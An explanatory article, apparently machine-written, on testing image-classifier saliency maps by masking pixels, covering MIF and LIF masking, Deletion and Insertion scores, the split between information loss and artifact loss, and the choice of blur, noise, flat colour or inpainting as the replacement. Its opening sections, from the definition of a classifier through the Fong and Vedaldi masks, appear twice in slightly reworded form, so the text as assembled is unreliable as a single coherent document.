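# Separating information loss from masking artifacts when testing saliency maps

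## What a masking test measures and why accuracy falls for two reasons

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "goldfish" or "street sign". The class with the highest score is its prediction, and its accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the prediction matches the correct label. Most current classifiers are neural networks fitted to large collections of labelled photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained theirs on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a public collection. Such a network has millions of parameters, and reading them does not reveal why it classified a particular picture as a goldfish.

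A saliency map gives each pixel a score that estimates how much it matters to the model's prediction. People usually view the map as a heatmap over the image. There are dozens of saliency methods for producing these maps, and their results often disagree, so we need to test the maps for fidelity, which is how accurately they describe what the model relies on.

A saliency map's fidelity to the model is hard to check because there is no correct map to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Human judgement is a poor substitute. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note in *RISE* that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road it is on, so a map that correctly marked the road would score lower when compared with a box that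 a person had drawn around the car.

The usual test of a saliency map uses the model itself. The tester masks the pixels with the highest scores, runs the model again and sees how far accuracy falls. If the map is right, accuracy should fall steeply. But masking also makes the photograph look unnatural, and that alone can lower accuracy.

### Four saliency methods

*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to measure this problem. It compares four saliency methods, all of which start from the gradient, the rate at which the score for a class changes when a pixel's value changes slightly.

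Vanilla gradient ranks pixels directly by the magnitude of that rate, from largest to smallest. Simonyan and colleagues compute the rate for every pixel with a single backward pass through the network.

Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often black, to the actual image. This helps when the score has levelled off at the actual image, where a pixel's gradient can be close to zero even though the pixel matters.

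*SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their vanilla gradient maps. Brocki and Chung used 15 copies.

Squared SmoothGrad squares each noisy map before averaging them. Hooker and colleagues describe it as an unpublished variant that was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code.

The black reference image in Integrated Gradients is part of the saliency method. The tester later chooses a replacement for the masked pixels separately, although papers call both the reference image and the replacement a "baseline".

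### The test step by step

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) established the usual masking test for colour photographs. The simplest form of the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the saliency map of an image and sort the pixels by score.
2. Choose a fraction n of the pixels to mask, and write down a mask M of the same size as the image, with 0 at each pixel to replace and 1 at each pixel to keep.
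3. Fill the gap. With X for the original image and A for an image that supplies the replacement, the masked image is P = X·M + A·(1−M), where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel.
4. Do the same for every image in the test set, each with its own map, and measure the model's accuracy on the masked images.
5. Raise n and repeat.

The equation in step 3 keeps the original pixel where M is 1 and takes the pixel from A where M is 0. A can be flat grey, random noise or a blurred copy of X, and each has drawbacks. Brocki and Chung used a blurred copy. Their classifier, a widely used network called ResNet-50, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, so at n = 0.2 about 10,000 pixels of each image came from the blurred copy.

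The curve of accuracy against n can be produced by masking pixels in either of two orders. Most-important-first (MIF) masking starts with the highest-scoring pixels, and a good map should make accuracy drop early. Samek and colleagues, and many after them, call this "most relevant first", or MoRF. Least-important-first (LIF) masking starts with the lowest-scoring pixels, and a good map should keep accuracy nearly unchanged until many pixels have been masked. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes MIF masking as a test of whether the marked pixels are necessary for the prediction and LIF masking as a test of whether they are sufficient for it.

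To compare methods it is convenient to boil each curve down to one number. F(n) is the area between the original accuracy and the MIF curve, from no masking up to the fraction n. U(n) is the same area for the LIF curve. Take an invented classifier with an accuracy of 0.80 on unmasked images:

| Fraction masked | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MIF | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, LIF | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

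Under MIF masking the losses are 0, 0.30 and 0.50. Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the two strips gives

F(0.2) = 0.1 × (0 + 0.30)/2 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.015 + 0.040 = 0.055.

Under LIF masking the losses are 0, 0.02 and 0.06, so

U(0.2) = 0.1 × (0 + 0.02)/2 + 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.06)/2 = 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005.

These areas look small because n is small. Dividing by n gives the average loss over the masked range, which is 27.5 percentage points for MIF and 2.5 for LIF. The largest possible F(0.2) is 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a classifier whose accuracy drops to zero at the first masked pixel. The choice of n also matters, because a curve that has already reached the floor can't distinguish a good map from a better one. Brocki and Chung report that at n = 0.4 most of the accuracy was lost under every masking order except a random one.

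The original set-up of Samek and colleagues differs in some details that recur in the literature. They replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, stopping after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the process 10 times to average out the randomness. They recorded the model's score for the class it had predicted instead of its accuracy. Their summary measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop in that score over the steps, so it is closely related to F. They also masked blocks in random order for comparison, an early example of a control mask.

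### Deletion and Insertion

Two widely used versions, both from Petsiuk and colleagues, also track the model's output on each image, specifically the probability that the model gives to the class under study.

Deletion sets pixels to zero in batches, highest score first, until none of the image remains. The result is the area under the probability curve, and smaller is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the saliency method proposed by Petsiuk and colleagues scored 0.108 on Deletion and 0.727 on Insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method. Probability is more sensitive to masking than accuracy is. If masking lowers the probability of "goldfish" from 0.9 to 0.6, the Deletion curve falls, but accuracy doesn't change because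 goldfish is still the top class.

Insertion is LIF masking run backwards. Restoring the top 30% of an image's pixels produces the same image as removing the bottom 70% by LIF masking, so the DFKI catalogue treats the two as equivalent. They are equivalent only if both use the same replacement for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant for Deletion and a blur for Insertion, so their two scores differ in the replacement as well as in the order of masking.

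Some researchers trust Deletion more than Insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that Deletion starts from the real image and so queries the model close to it, whereas Insertion starts from an arbitrary image far away. This is fair for the early steps, but a Deletion run that continues to the end passes through images as odd as the ones Insertion starts with, and the area under the curve includes them.

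### Lost information or an unnatural image

In the invented example, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when the tester masked the top tenth of the pixels, but two different causes could produce that same curve. The masked pixels may have shown the goldfish, leaving little to recognise. Or the goldfish may still have been plainly visible, and the network failed because masking added several thousand flat grey dots with hard edges, unlike anything in its training images.

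Hooker and colleagues argue that masking a photograph breaks a basic assumption of machine learning, that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The masked photograph is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the training images, so the model's behaviour on it is a poor guide to how the model normally behaves. They conclude that, without retraining, one cannot tell whether accuracy fell because the distribution shifted or because the removed pixels were informative.

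Photographs can be out of distribution even before they are masked. Samek and colleagues tested gradient maps on a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes. On test pictures from that collection, the maps identified important regions better than a random order did, at least for the first steps. On pictures from SUN397, another scene collection, the maps did worse than random. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the SUN397 pictures lying outside the network's training distribution, where its gradients mean little. They did not test that explanation separately, but it suggests that leaving the training distribution can make the map unreliable, as well as the test of the map.

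Brocki and Chung write the problem as a sum:

F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A.

F_I and U_I are the information loss, the part of each area that comes from removing information the model used. F_A and U_A are the artifact loss, defined as the rest of each area, so the sums hold by definition. The experiment measures F and U. We cannot measure their four components directly, and at best we can bound them with additional masks and assumptions.

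In the invented example, F was 0.055, which fits two explanations equally well. If F_I = 0.050 and F_A = 0.005, the map identified the pixels that matter. If F_I = 0.010 and F_A = 0.045, the map mostly produced a pattern of holes that disrupts the network. The small U of 0.005 does not show which explanation is right. It limits the artifact loss under LIF masking, provided that removing information never helps the model, but the LIF mask covers other pixels in another arrangement, so F_A may be very different from U_A.

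Artifacts could distort a ranking of saliency methods if they lower accuracy more for some methods than for others. An equal effect would add the same constant to every F and leave the order unchanged. But one method may mark a compact patch while another scatters the same number of pixels over the whole image, and the scattered mask creates far more edges. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a similar danger in designing their own method, which also works by masking. They warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, meaning that slight changes in pixel values change the model's confidence a lot. They therefore draw coarse masks of 7 by 7 cells and enlarge them smoothly.

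Artifacts can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the region restored on a plain canvas is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon.

### Masks that exploit the network

The most vivid demonstration of artifacts comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They were not testing saliency maps made by others. They wanted to build a map by searching directly for the smallest mask that destroys a prediction. In the notation used above, the search minimises

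λ·Σ(1−M) + f_c(P),

where the first term is a penalty on the amount masked, with λ setting its weight, and f_c(P) is the model's score for class c on the masked image. The entries of M may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly masked, and the search adjusts them step by step by following the gradient.

A naive search often found something other than the object. For one picture of a cup, masked jointly with a constant colour, noise and blur, it produced a mask of highly structured swirls along the rim, and the network (GoogLeNet, another standard classifier) no longer recognised the picture. For a picture of a pole against the sky, masked with a constant colour, it drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. Recognition failed again, even though the pole, the supposed evidence, was still there. Fong and Vedaldi found noise and constant colours more prone to this than blur, because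 noise and constant colours allow sharp colour contrasts.

They addressed this by shifting the mask a few random pixels during the search, so that it could not depend on exact positions. They also made the mask smooth by building it at low resolution and penalising abrupt changes. They then simplified the resulting masks further and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images with all three replacements. The class scores dropped quickly with each one, which is some evidence that the smoothed masks had found regions that matter rather than a weakness to one kind of replacement.

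The cup and the pole show that a mask can defeat a classifier while leaving the object visible. They don't show how large F_A is for a typical map, because those masks were found by searching for ones that break the network, and a vanilla gradient map involves no such search. I wouldn't assume from that difference that F_A is small for ordinary maps, though.

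## What a masking test measures and why accuracy falls for two reasons

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture for each class it can recognise, such as "goldfish" or "street sign". The class with the highest score is its prediction, and its accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained theirs on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a public collection. Such a network has millions of parameters, and reading them does not explain why it called a particular picture a goldfish.

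A saliency map estimates how much each pixel in an image matters to a model's prediction, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Many procedures, called saliency methods, can produce these maps, and they often give different maps for the same prediction. The maps therefore need to be tested for fidelity, which is how accurately they describe what the model relies on.

The fidelity of a saliency map is hard to check because there is no correct map to compare it with. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Human judgement is a poor substitute for a correct map. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a classifier that may recognise a car partly by the road it is on. A map that correctly marked the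 road would lose points when compared with a box that a person had drawn around the car.

Testers usually check a saliency map on the model itself by masking the pixels with the highest scores, running the model again and measuring how far accuracy falls. If the map is right, accuracy should fall steeply. But masking also makes a photograph look unnatural, and accuracy can fall for that reason alone.

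### Four saliency methods

Brocki and Chung (2022) tried to measure this second cause in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, using four saliency methods. All four start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class changes with a small change in a pixel's value.

Vanilla gradient ranks pixels directly by the magnitude of that rate, from largest to smallest. Simonyan and colleagues compute the rate for every pixel with a single backward pass through the network.

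Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image. This helps when the score has levelled off at the actual image, where a pixel that matters can have a gradient close to zero.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their vanilla gradient maps. Brocki and Chung used 15 copies.

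Squared SmoothGrad squares the noisy maps before averaging them. Hooker and colleagues describe it as an unpublished variant that was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code.

Papers use "baseline" for two separate choices. One is the black reference image in Integrated Gradients, which is part of the saliency method. The other is the replacement, which is whatever the tester later puts in place of the masked pixels.

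### The test step by step

Later masking tests on colour photographs followed the procedure in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Its simplest form is as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image and sort the pixels by score.
2. Choose a fraction n of the pixels to mask, and write down a mask M of the same size as the image, with 0 at each pixel to replace and 1 at each pixel to keep.
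3. Fill the gap. With X for the original image and A for an image that supplies the replacement, the masked image is P = X·M + A·(1−M), where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel.
4. Do the same for every image in the test set, each with its own map, and measure the model's accuracy on the masked images.
5. Raise n and repeat.

In the equation in step 3, the second term is zero where M is 1, so the original pixel is kept. Where M is 0, the pixel comes from A. The image A can be a flat grey, random noise or a blurred copy of X, and each has drawbacks. Brocki and Chung used a blurred copy. Their classifier, a widely used network called ResNet-50, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels, so at n = 0.2 about 10,000 pixels of each image came from the blurred copy.

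We can plot accuracy against n for two masking orders. Most-important-first (MIF) masking starts with the highest-scoring pixels, so if the map is good, accuracy should drop early. Least-important-first (LIF) masking starts with the lowest-scoring pixels, so if the map is good, accuracy should stay nearly unchanged until many pixels are masked. Samek and colleagues, and many after them, call MIF "most relevant first" (MoRF). According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, MIF masking tests whether the marked pixels are necessary for the prediction, and LIF masking tests whether they are sufficient.

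To compare methods it is convenient to boil each curve down to one number. F(n) is the area between the original accuracy and the MIF curve, from no masking up to the fraction n. U(n) is the same area for the LIF curve. Take an invented classifier with an accuracy of 0.80 on unmasked images:

| Fraction masked | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MIF | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, LIF | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

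Under MIF masking the losses are 0, 0.30 and 0.50. Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the two strips gives

F(0.2) = 0.1 × (0 + 0.30)/2 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.015 + 0.040 = 0.055.

Under LIF masking the losses are 0, 0.02 and 0.06, so

U(0.2) = 0.1 × (0 + 0.02)/2 + 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.06)/2 = 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005.

These areas look small because n is small. Dividing by n gives the average loss over the masked range, which is 27.5 percentage points for MIF and 2.5 for LIF. F(0.2) can be at most 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16, the value for a classifier whose accuracy dropped to zero at the first masked pixel. The choice of n also matters because once the curves reach the floor, they no longer separate a good map from a better one. Brocki and Chung report that by n = 0.4, masking had removed most of the accuracy for all four methods, but not for a random ordering.

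The original set-up of Samek and colleagues differs in some details that recur across this literature. They masked blocks of 9 by 9 pixels by filling them with random values, and stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this 10 times to even out the randomness, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They recorded the model's score for the class it had predicted, rather than accuracy. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drop in that score over the steps, so it is closely related to F. For comparison, they also masked blocks in random order, an early example of a control mask, which does not follow the order of the map under test.

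### Deletion and Insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two versions of the masking test that also track, for each image, the probability the model assigns to the class under study.

Deletion sets pixels to zero in batches, highest score first, until none of the image remains. The method's score is the area under the probability curve, and a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, also highest score first, and a larger area is better. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the saliency method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed scored 0.108 on Deletion and 0.727 on Insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method. Probability is more sensitive to masking than accuracy is. If masking lowers the probability of "goldfish" from 0.9 to 0.6, the Deletion curve drops, but accuracy doesn't change because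 goldfish is still the top class.

Insertion is LIF masking in reverse. Restoring the top 30% of an image's pixels produces the same image as removing the bottom 70% with LIF masking, so the DFKI catalogue treats the two as equivalent. They are equivalent only if both use the same replacement for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant for Deletion and a blur for Insertion, so their two scores differ in the replacement as well as in the order in which pixels are removed.

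Some researchers trust Deletion more than Insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that Deletion starts from the real image and so queries the model close to it, whereas Insertion starts from an arbitrary image far away and tends to reward spread-out maps. The point about distance is fair for the early steps, but a Deletion run that continues to the end passes through images as odd as those Insertion begins with, and the area under the curve includes them.

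### Lost information or an unnatural image

In the invented example, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when the tester masked the top tenth of the pixels. This drop could have two causes, and the curve would look the same for either. The masked pixels may have shown the goldfish, leaving little to recognise. Or the goldfish may still have been plain to see, and the network failed because masking added several thousand flat grey dots with hard edges, and its training data had no pictures like that.

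Hooker and colleagues point out that masking breaks a basic assumption of machine learning, that training and test data come from the same distribution. A masked photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training images, so the model's behaviour on it is a poor guide to how the model normally behaves. Without retraining, they argue, one cannot tell whether accuracy fell because of the shift in distribution or because the removed pixels were informative.

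Photographs can be out of distribution before anyone masks them. Samek and colleagues tested gradient maps on a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes. On test pictures from MIT Places, the maps picked out important regions better than a random order did, at least for the first steps. On pictures from SUN397, another scene collection, the maps did worse than random. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the SUN397 pictures lying outside the network's training data. They did not test that explanation separately, but if it is right, leaving the training distribution can spoil both the map and the test of it.

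Brocki and Chung write the problem as a pair of sums:

F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A.

F_I and U_I are the information loss, the part of each area that comes from removing information the model used. F_A and U_A are the artifact loss, which is the rest of each area, so the sums hold by definition. We can measure F and U in an experiment, but we can't directly measure the four terms on the right-hand sides. At best, we can bound them with additional masks and assumptions.

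In the invented example, the F of 0.055 could consist of F_I = 0.050 and F_A = 0.005, in which case the map identified the pixels that matter. It could equally consist of F_I = 0.010 and F_A = 0.045, in which case the map mostly produced a pattern of holes that disrupts the network. The small U of 0.005 does not show which split is correct, because the LIF mask covers different pixels in a different arrangement, so F_A could be very different from U_A.

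If artifacts lowered accuracy equally for every saliency method, they would add the same constant to every F and leave the ranking of methods unchanged. But their effect may vary with the shape of the mask. One method may mark a compact patch while another scatters the same number of pixels over the whole image, which creates far more edges. Petsiuk and colleagues addressed a similar problem in their own saliency method, which also works by masking. They warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, in which a slight change in pixel values greatly changes the model's confidence. They therefore draw coarse masks of 7 by 7 cells and enlarge them smoothly.

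Artifacts can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the region restored on a plain canvas is oval, the classifier may label the picture a balloon.

### Masks that exploit the network

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, came across artifacts while building a saliency method of their own. They searched directly for the smallest mask that destroys a prediction. In the notation used above, the search minimises

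λ·Σ(1−M) + f_c(P),

where the first term is a penalty on the amount masked, with λ setting its weight, and f_c(P) is the model's score for class c on the masked image. The entries of M may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly masked, and the search adjusts them step by step by following the gradient.

When run naively, the search tended to find something other than the object. For a picture of a cup, with constant, noise and blur replacements applied jointly, it produced a mask of highly structured swirls along the rim, and the network (GoogLeNet, another standard classifier) no longer recognised the picture. For a picture with a pole against the sky, with a constant replacement, it put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, and recognition failed even though the pole, the supposed evidence, was still in place. According to Fong and Vedaldi, noise and constant colours produce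 such artifacts more easily than blur because they allow sharp colour contrasts.

To prevent this, they shifted the image by a few random pixels relative to the mask during the search, so that the mask could not depend on exact positions. They also forced the mask to be smooth by building it at low resolution and penalising abrupt changes. They then simplified the resulting masks further and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three replacements. Class scores dropped quickly under all three, which is some evidence that the smoothed masks covered regions that matter and that the drop was not just due to a weakness to one kind of replacement.

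It is less clear how far this carries over to an ordinary masking test. The cup and pole examples show that a mask can defeat a classifier while leaving the object visible, but they do not show how large F_A is for a typical map, because Fong and Vedaldi optimised their masks to lower the score and a vanilla gradient map is not optimised in that way. Pixels at which the network is merely fragile could still rank high in both, because the optimisation follows a gradient closely related to the one that a vanilla gradient map displays.

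### Current use

Masking tests are still standard. The DFKI catalogue lists more than 70 studies from 2015 to 2024 under this family of metrics. In their July survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) still count the drop after removing top-ranked features, and the Insertion and Deletion curves, among the principal ways to evaluate a saliency method. They note that the first is distorted by out-of-distribution inputs, where in their view the model is extrapolating. They also note that the Insertion and Deletion curves depend strongly on the replacement, which is the canvas from which Insertion starts or the value that Deletion writes over the image. Two Deletion scores for the same map on the same model are therefore comparable only if both testers used the same replacement.

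## Choosing what replaces the masked pixels

A classifier needs a value at every pixel, so a tester who masks part of a photograph has to replace the masked pixels with other values, which the network processes like the rest of the picture. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) say that a replacement should remove the information the masked pixels carried and keep the picture close enough to the training images for the network's output to be meaningful. Removing too little information makes F_I too small, and making the picture too unlike the training images inflates F_A.

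### Flat colours and random noise

Setting the masked pixels to zero is the most common choice, but zero does not always mean black. Many networks take standardised inputs, from which the software has subtracted the average colour of the training images. For those networks, zero means that average colour, usually a grey. Two papers that both report "zeroing" may therefore have used different replacements.

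Some testers deliberately use the average colour of either the whole dataset or the image being masked. The image's own average stands out less against its surroundings, but it also gives the network information about the picture, as when an underwater photograph gets blue patches.

A flat colour erases the original values at the masked pixels and adds hard borders around them, but it removes less information when the map marks thin structures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared the dataset average with random colours on a small convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. They point out that painting every pixel along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast but does not remove the edge, because a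 grey line still marks where the two regions meet. Random colours break up the line, and maps that mostly mark edges scored better under MIF masking when the replacement was random.

Random noise can itself lower accuracy. Brocki and Chung masked pixels in ImageNet images in the order given by squared SmoothGrad and replaced them with uniform noise, the image's average value or a blurred copy of the image. Accuracy fell fastest with noise and most gradually with blur, under both MIF and LIF masking. The masked pixels were the same in all three runs, so the extra loss came from the replacement. Some of that loss may reflect more thorough removal of information, but the pixels masked under LIF should have held little useful information, so disturbance from the noise is the likelier cause. The report later uses the gap between noise and a constant colour to derive a lower bound on artifact loss.

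### Setting the strength of a blur

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the radius σ sets the size of that neighbourhood. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves broad areas of colour. It adds few sharp borders, because a blurred pixel usually resembles the pixels around it. A small σ creates almost no artifact but also removes almost no information. As σ becomes very large, the blurred copy approaches a single flat colour, which creates hard borders again.

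Brocki and Chung chose σ by blurring entire images, with no mask, and measuring ResNet-50's accuracy at a range of radii. They reasoned that an effective replacement should bring accuracy very close to zero when it covers the whole image. They settled conservatively on σ = 14 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, which turns a photograph into a smooth colour gradient with no recognisable object. They preferred blur to noise and the flat colour because it met the accuracy requirement with the smallest U, and a smaller U gives a tighter upper bound on artifact loss.

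The radius of 14 does not transfer directly to other set-ups. It is a sixteenth of the image width, so the corresponding radius would be 28 for an image 448 pixels wide and 2 for a CIFAR-10 image. These are only starting points, because another network may tolerate more or less blur. Calibrating the radius takes one pass over the test set for each value tried. The target accuracy also depends on the number of classes. Guessing gives about 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is close to zero, but 10% on ten equally common classes. With few classes, the tester should look for the radius at which accuracy reaches chance.

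Brocki and Chung call their rule a minimum requirement, and meeting it does not guarantee that the blur has removed all useful information. A fully blurred photograph is an out-of-distribution input, so the network may fail on it even though useful colour information remains. That information may matter more when the rest of the picture is sharp. At σ = 14, a pixel contributes less than a thousandth of its own replacement, but its neighbours supply much of the rest and tend to be similar to it, so a blurred patch of sky keeps its colour.

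### Inpainting with a generative model

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the masked region with new content that fits the surroundings. The result may look like an ordinary photograph, without borders or grey patches, so inpainting seems to solve the problem of unnatural images.

Picard and colleagues show why filling the masked pixels with a generative model can fail. A classifier might recognise a husky only by the snow behind it, in which case a correct saliency map marks the snow. When the tester masks the snow, the generative model fills the gap based on what is left, a dog in a winter landscape, and restores the snow. The prediction holds, so the correct map gets a bad score. A wrong map that marks the dog also gets a bad score, because the generative model fills the dog's outline with more snow, which adds evidence for the class and keeps the output high. The test therefore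 scores the correct map little or no better than the wrong one.

A second example uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace the masked pixels. One saliency method marked pixels scattered at random, and another marked a structured region. The generator reconstructed much the same scene in both cases, so the two maps would receive almost the same Deletion score. The test then depends on how well the generator reconstructs images as much as on the classifier.

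Inpainting removes information well when the classifier relies on an object that the surroundings do not predict. To know whether this holds, a tester would already need to know what the classifier relies on, which the map is supposed to reveal. Interpolating from neighbouring pixels, as in the noisy linear imputation described in a later section, has the same weakness in a milder form. Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should not depend on the image, though they allow that future generators may do better.

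### How the replacement decides the ranking

The choice of replacement can change which saliency method wins, even for a model simple enough to work out by hand. Consider a linear model with two input features,

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂,

and the input x = (0.1, 1), for which the output is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Value in this input | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change in output when set to zero | 0.3 | 1 |
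| Change in output when noise ξ is added | 3ξ | ξ |

Zeroing makes feature 2 look more important because that feature contributed more to this output. Adding the same amount of noise to either feature makes feature 1 look three times as important because the output is more sensitive to it.

Saliency methods split into the same two groups. For a linear model, vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights, here (3, 1). Gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, returns (0.3, 1). Picard and colleagues show that gradient × input orders the features in the same way as Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, RISE, and Occlusion, which masks one part of the input at a time and records the drop in the model's output.

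The best Deletion score is the smallest sum of the outputs after each step. With zeroing, masking a feature lowers the output at that step and every later one, so the feature that causes the largest drop should be masked first. Masking feature 2 first gives outputs of 0.3 and then 0, a sum of 0.3, while masking feature 1 first gives 1 and then 0, a sum of 1. Gradient × input and the methods that agree with it are therefore optimal, and the same argument works for any number of features.

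According to their Proposition 3.2, vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the replacement adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As written, the proposition has the wrong sign. Such noise is never negative and averages 0.5, so with positive weights it raises the output. Adding it to feature 1 first gives average outputs of 2.8 and then 3.3, which sum to 6.1. Adding it to feature 2 first gives 1.8 and then 3.3, which sum to 5.1. A smaller sum is better in Deletion, so the best order starts with the smallest weight, the reverse of the claimed order.

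The proposition becomes correct if the tester subtracts the noise, or if the score counts the size of the change in output and the weights are positive. Noise centred on zero would not make the original version correct, because it leaves the average output of a linear model unchanged, so every order gets the same score. The experiments also differ from the proof, because Picard and colleagues filled the masked pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. Their broader conclusion still holds, since zeroing and the size of the response to noise rank the features in opposite orders, as the table shows.

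Replacing feature i's value xᵢ with aᵢ lowers the output of a linear model by wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Integrated Gradients assigns the feature exactly this quantity if its reference image has the same values aᵢ. Using the same image as the reference and the replacement therefore gives Integrated Gradients an advantage, at least to the extent that the network behaves linearly. Brocki and Chung used different images, with a black reference and a blurred replacement.

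Picard and colleagues treat the disagreement as a fundamental instability of the test. A milder reading is that the two replacements measure different things. Zeroing measures how much a feature contributed compared with its absence, while small added noise measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the feature. On that reading, a masking test has no meaning until the tester specifies which of these it should measure.

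### Eleven replacements compared

To see how much this matters in real networks, Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images for Deletion. They used 11 replacements:

- flat colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's average colour, the dataset's median colour and the average colour of the image itself
- noise: uniform between 0 and 1, or drawn from a normal distribution
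- shuffled pixels, moved either across the whole image or only within a local area
- scrambled wave patterns: any image can be written as a sum of waves, and these two replacements shuffle either the strengths of the waves or their positions

Blur and inpainting are not among the eleven, so the comparison does not directly cover Brocki and Chung's choice.

They measured information removal by the network's logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. Lower average logits counted as more information removed. They measured unnaturalness as the distance between the altered image's internal features in the network and those of the nearest training image. This distance reflects what is unusual for this network, so two pictures that look equally odd to a person can receive different values.

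The two measures conflicted. Among the 11 replacements, those that lowered the logits more also moved the image further from the training data. However, a network can produce low logits on a strange image whose content is intact, so part of the measured removal could be an effect of artifacts rather than of lost information.

The ranking of saliency methods by Deletion changed considerably with the choice of replacement, while the ranking by Insertion hardly changed on the ResNet50. This stability does not count in Insertion's favour, because on average 80% of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the Deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Insertion rewards the map that brings the starting canvas back close to the training data in the fewest steps. The 80% figure quantifies the objection in *Making Sense of Dependence* that Insertion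 starts too far from the real image.

Picard and colleagues used nine replacements and 6,000 saliency maps to test Deletion and Insertion on a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. Deletion was as unreliable as before, and the Insertion rankings depended on the replacement much more than they had on the ResNet50. Insertion's stability on the ResNet50 was therefore partly due to that network. A score that combines the two masking orders, discussed in the next section, also varied with the replacement in their tests.

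They also gave the ResNet50 images containing only the replacement. For most of the eight replacements they tried, the network predicted a class with high confidence. A uniform grey square can activate features that the network associates with some class, even though it looks empty to a person. Deletion ends on such an image and Insertion begins with one. A replacement that produces a confident prediction by itself is a poor stand-in for missing information, and any tester can check for this in a few minutes.

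#### A replacement made for one network

Picard and colleagues propose to construct an image that is empty for the network under test. The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from a list of internal features, h(x). If every entry of h(x) is zero, the logits reduce to fixed offsets that do not depend on the picture. They therefore search for the image that minimises

‖h(x)‖²,

the sum of the squared features. To keep the result somewhat like a photograph, they fix the strengths of its wave patterns at the average for the dataset and adjust only their positions. The images they obtained for nine networks differ greatly, which supports their point that no single image is empty for every model.

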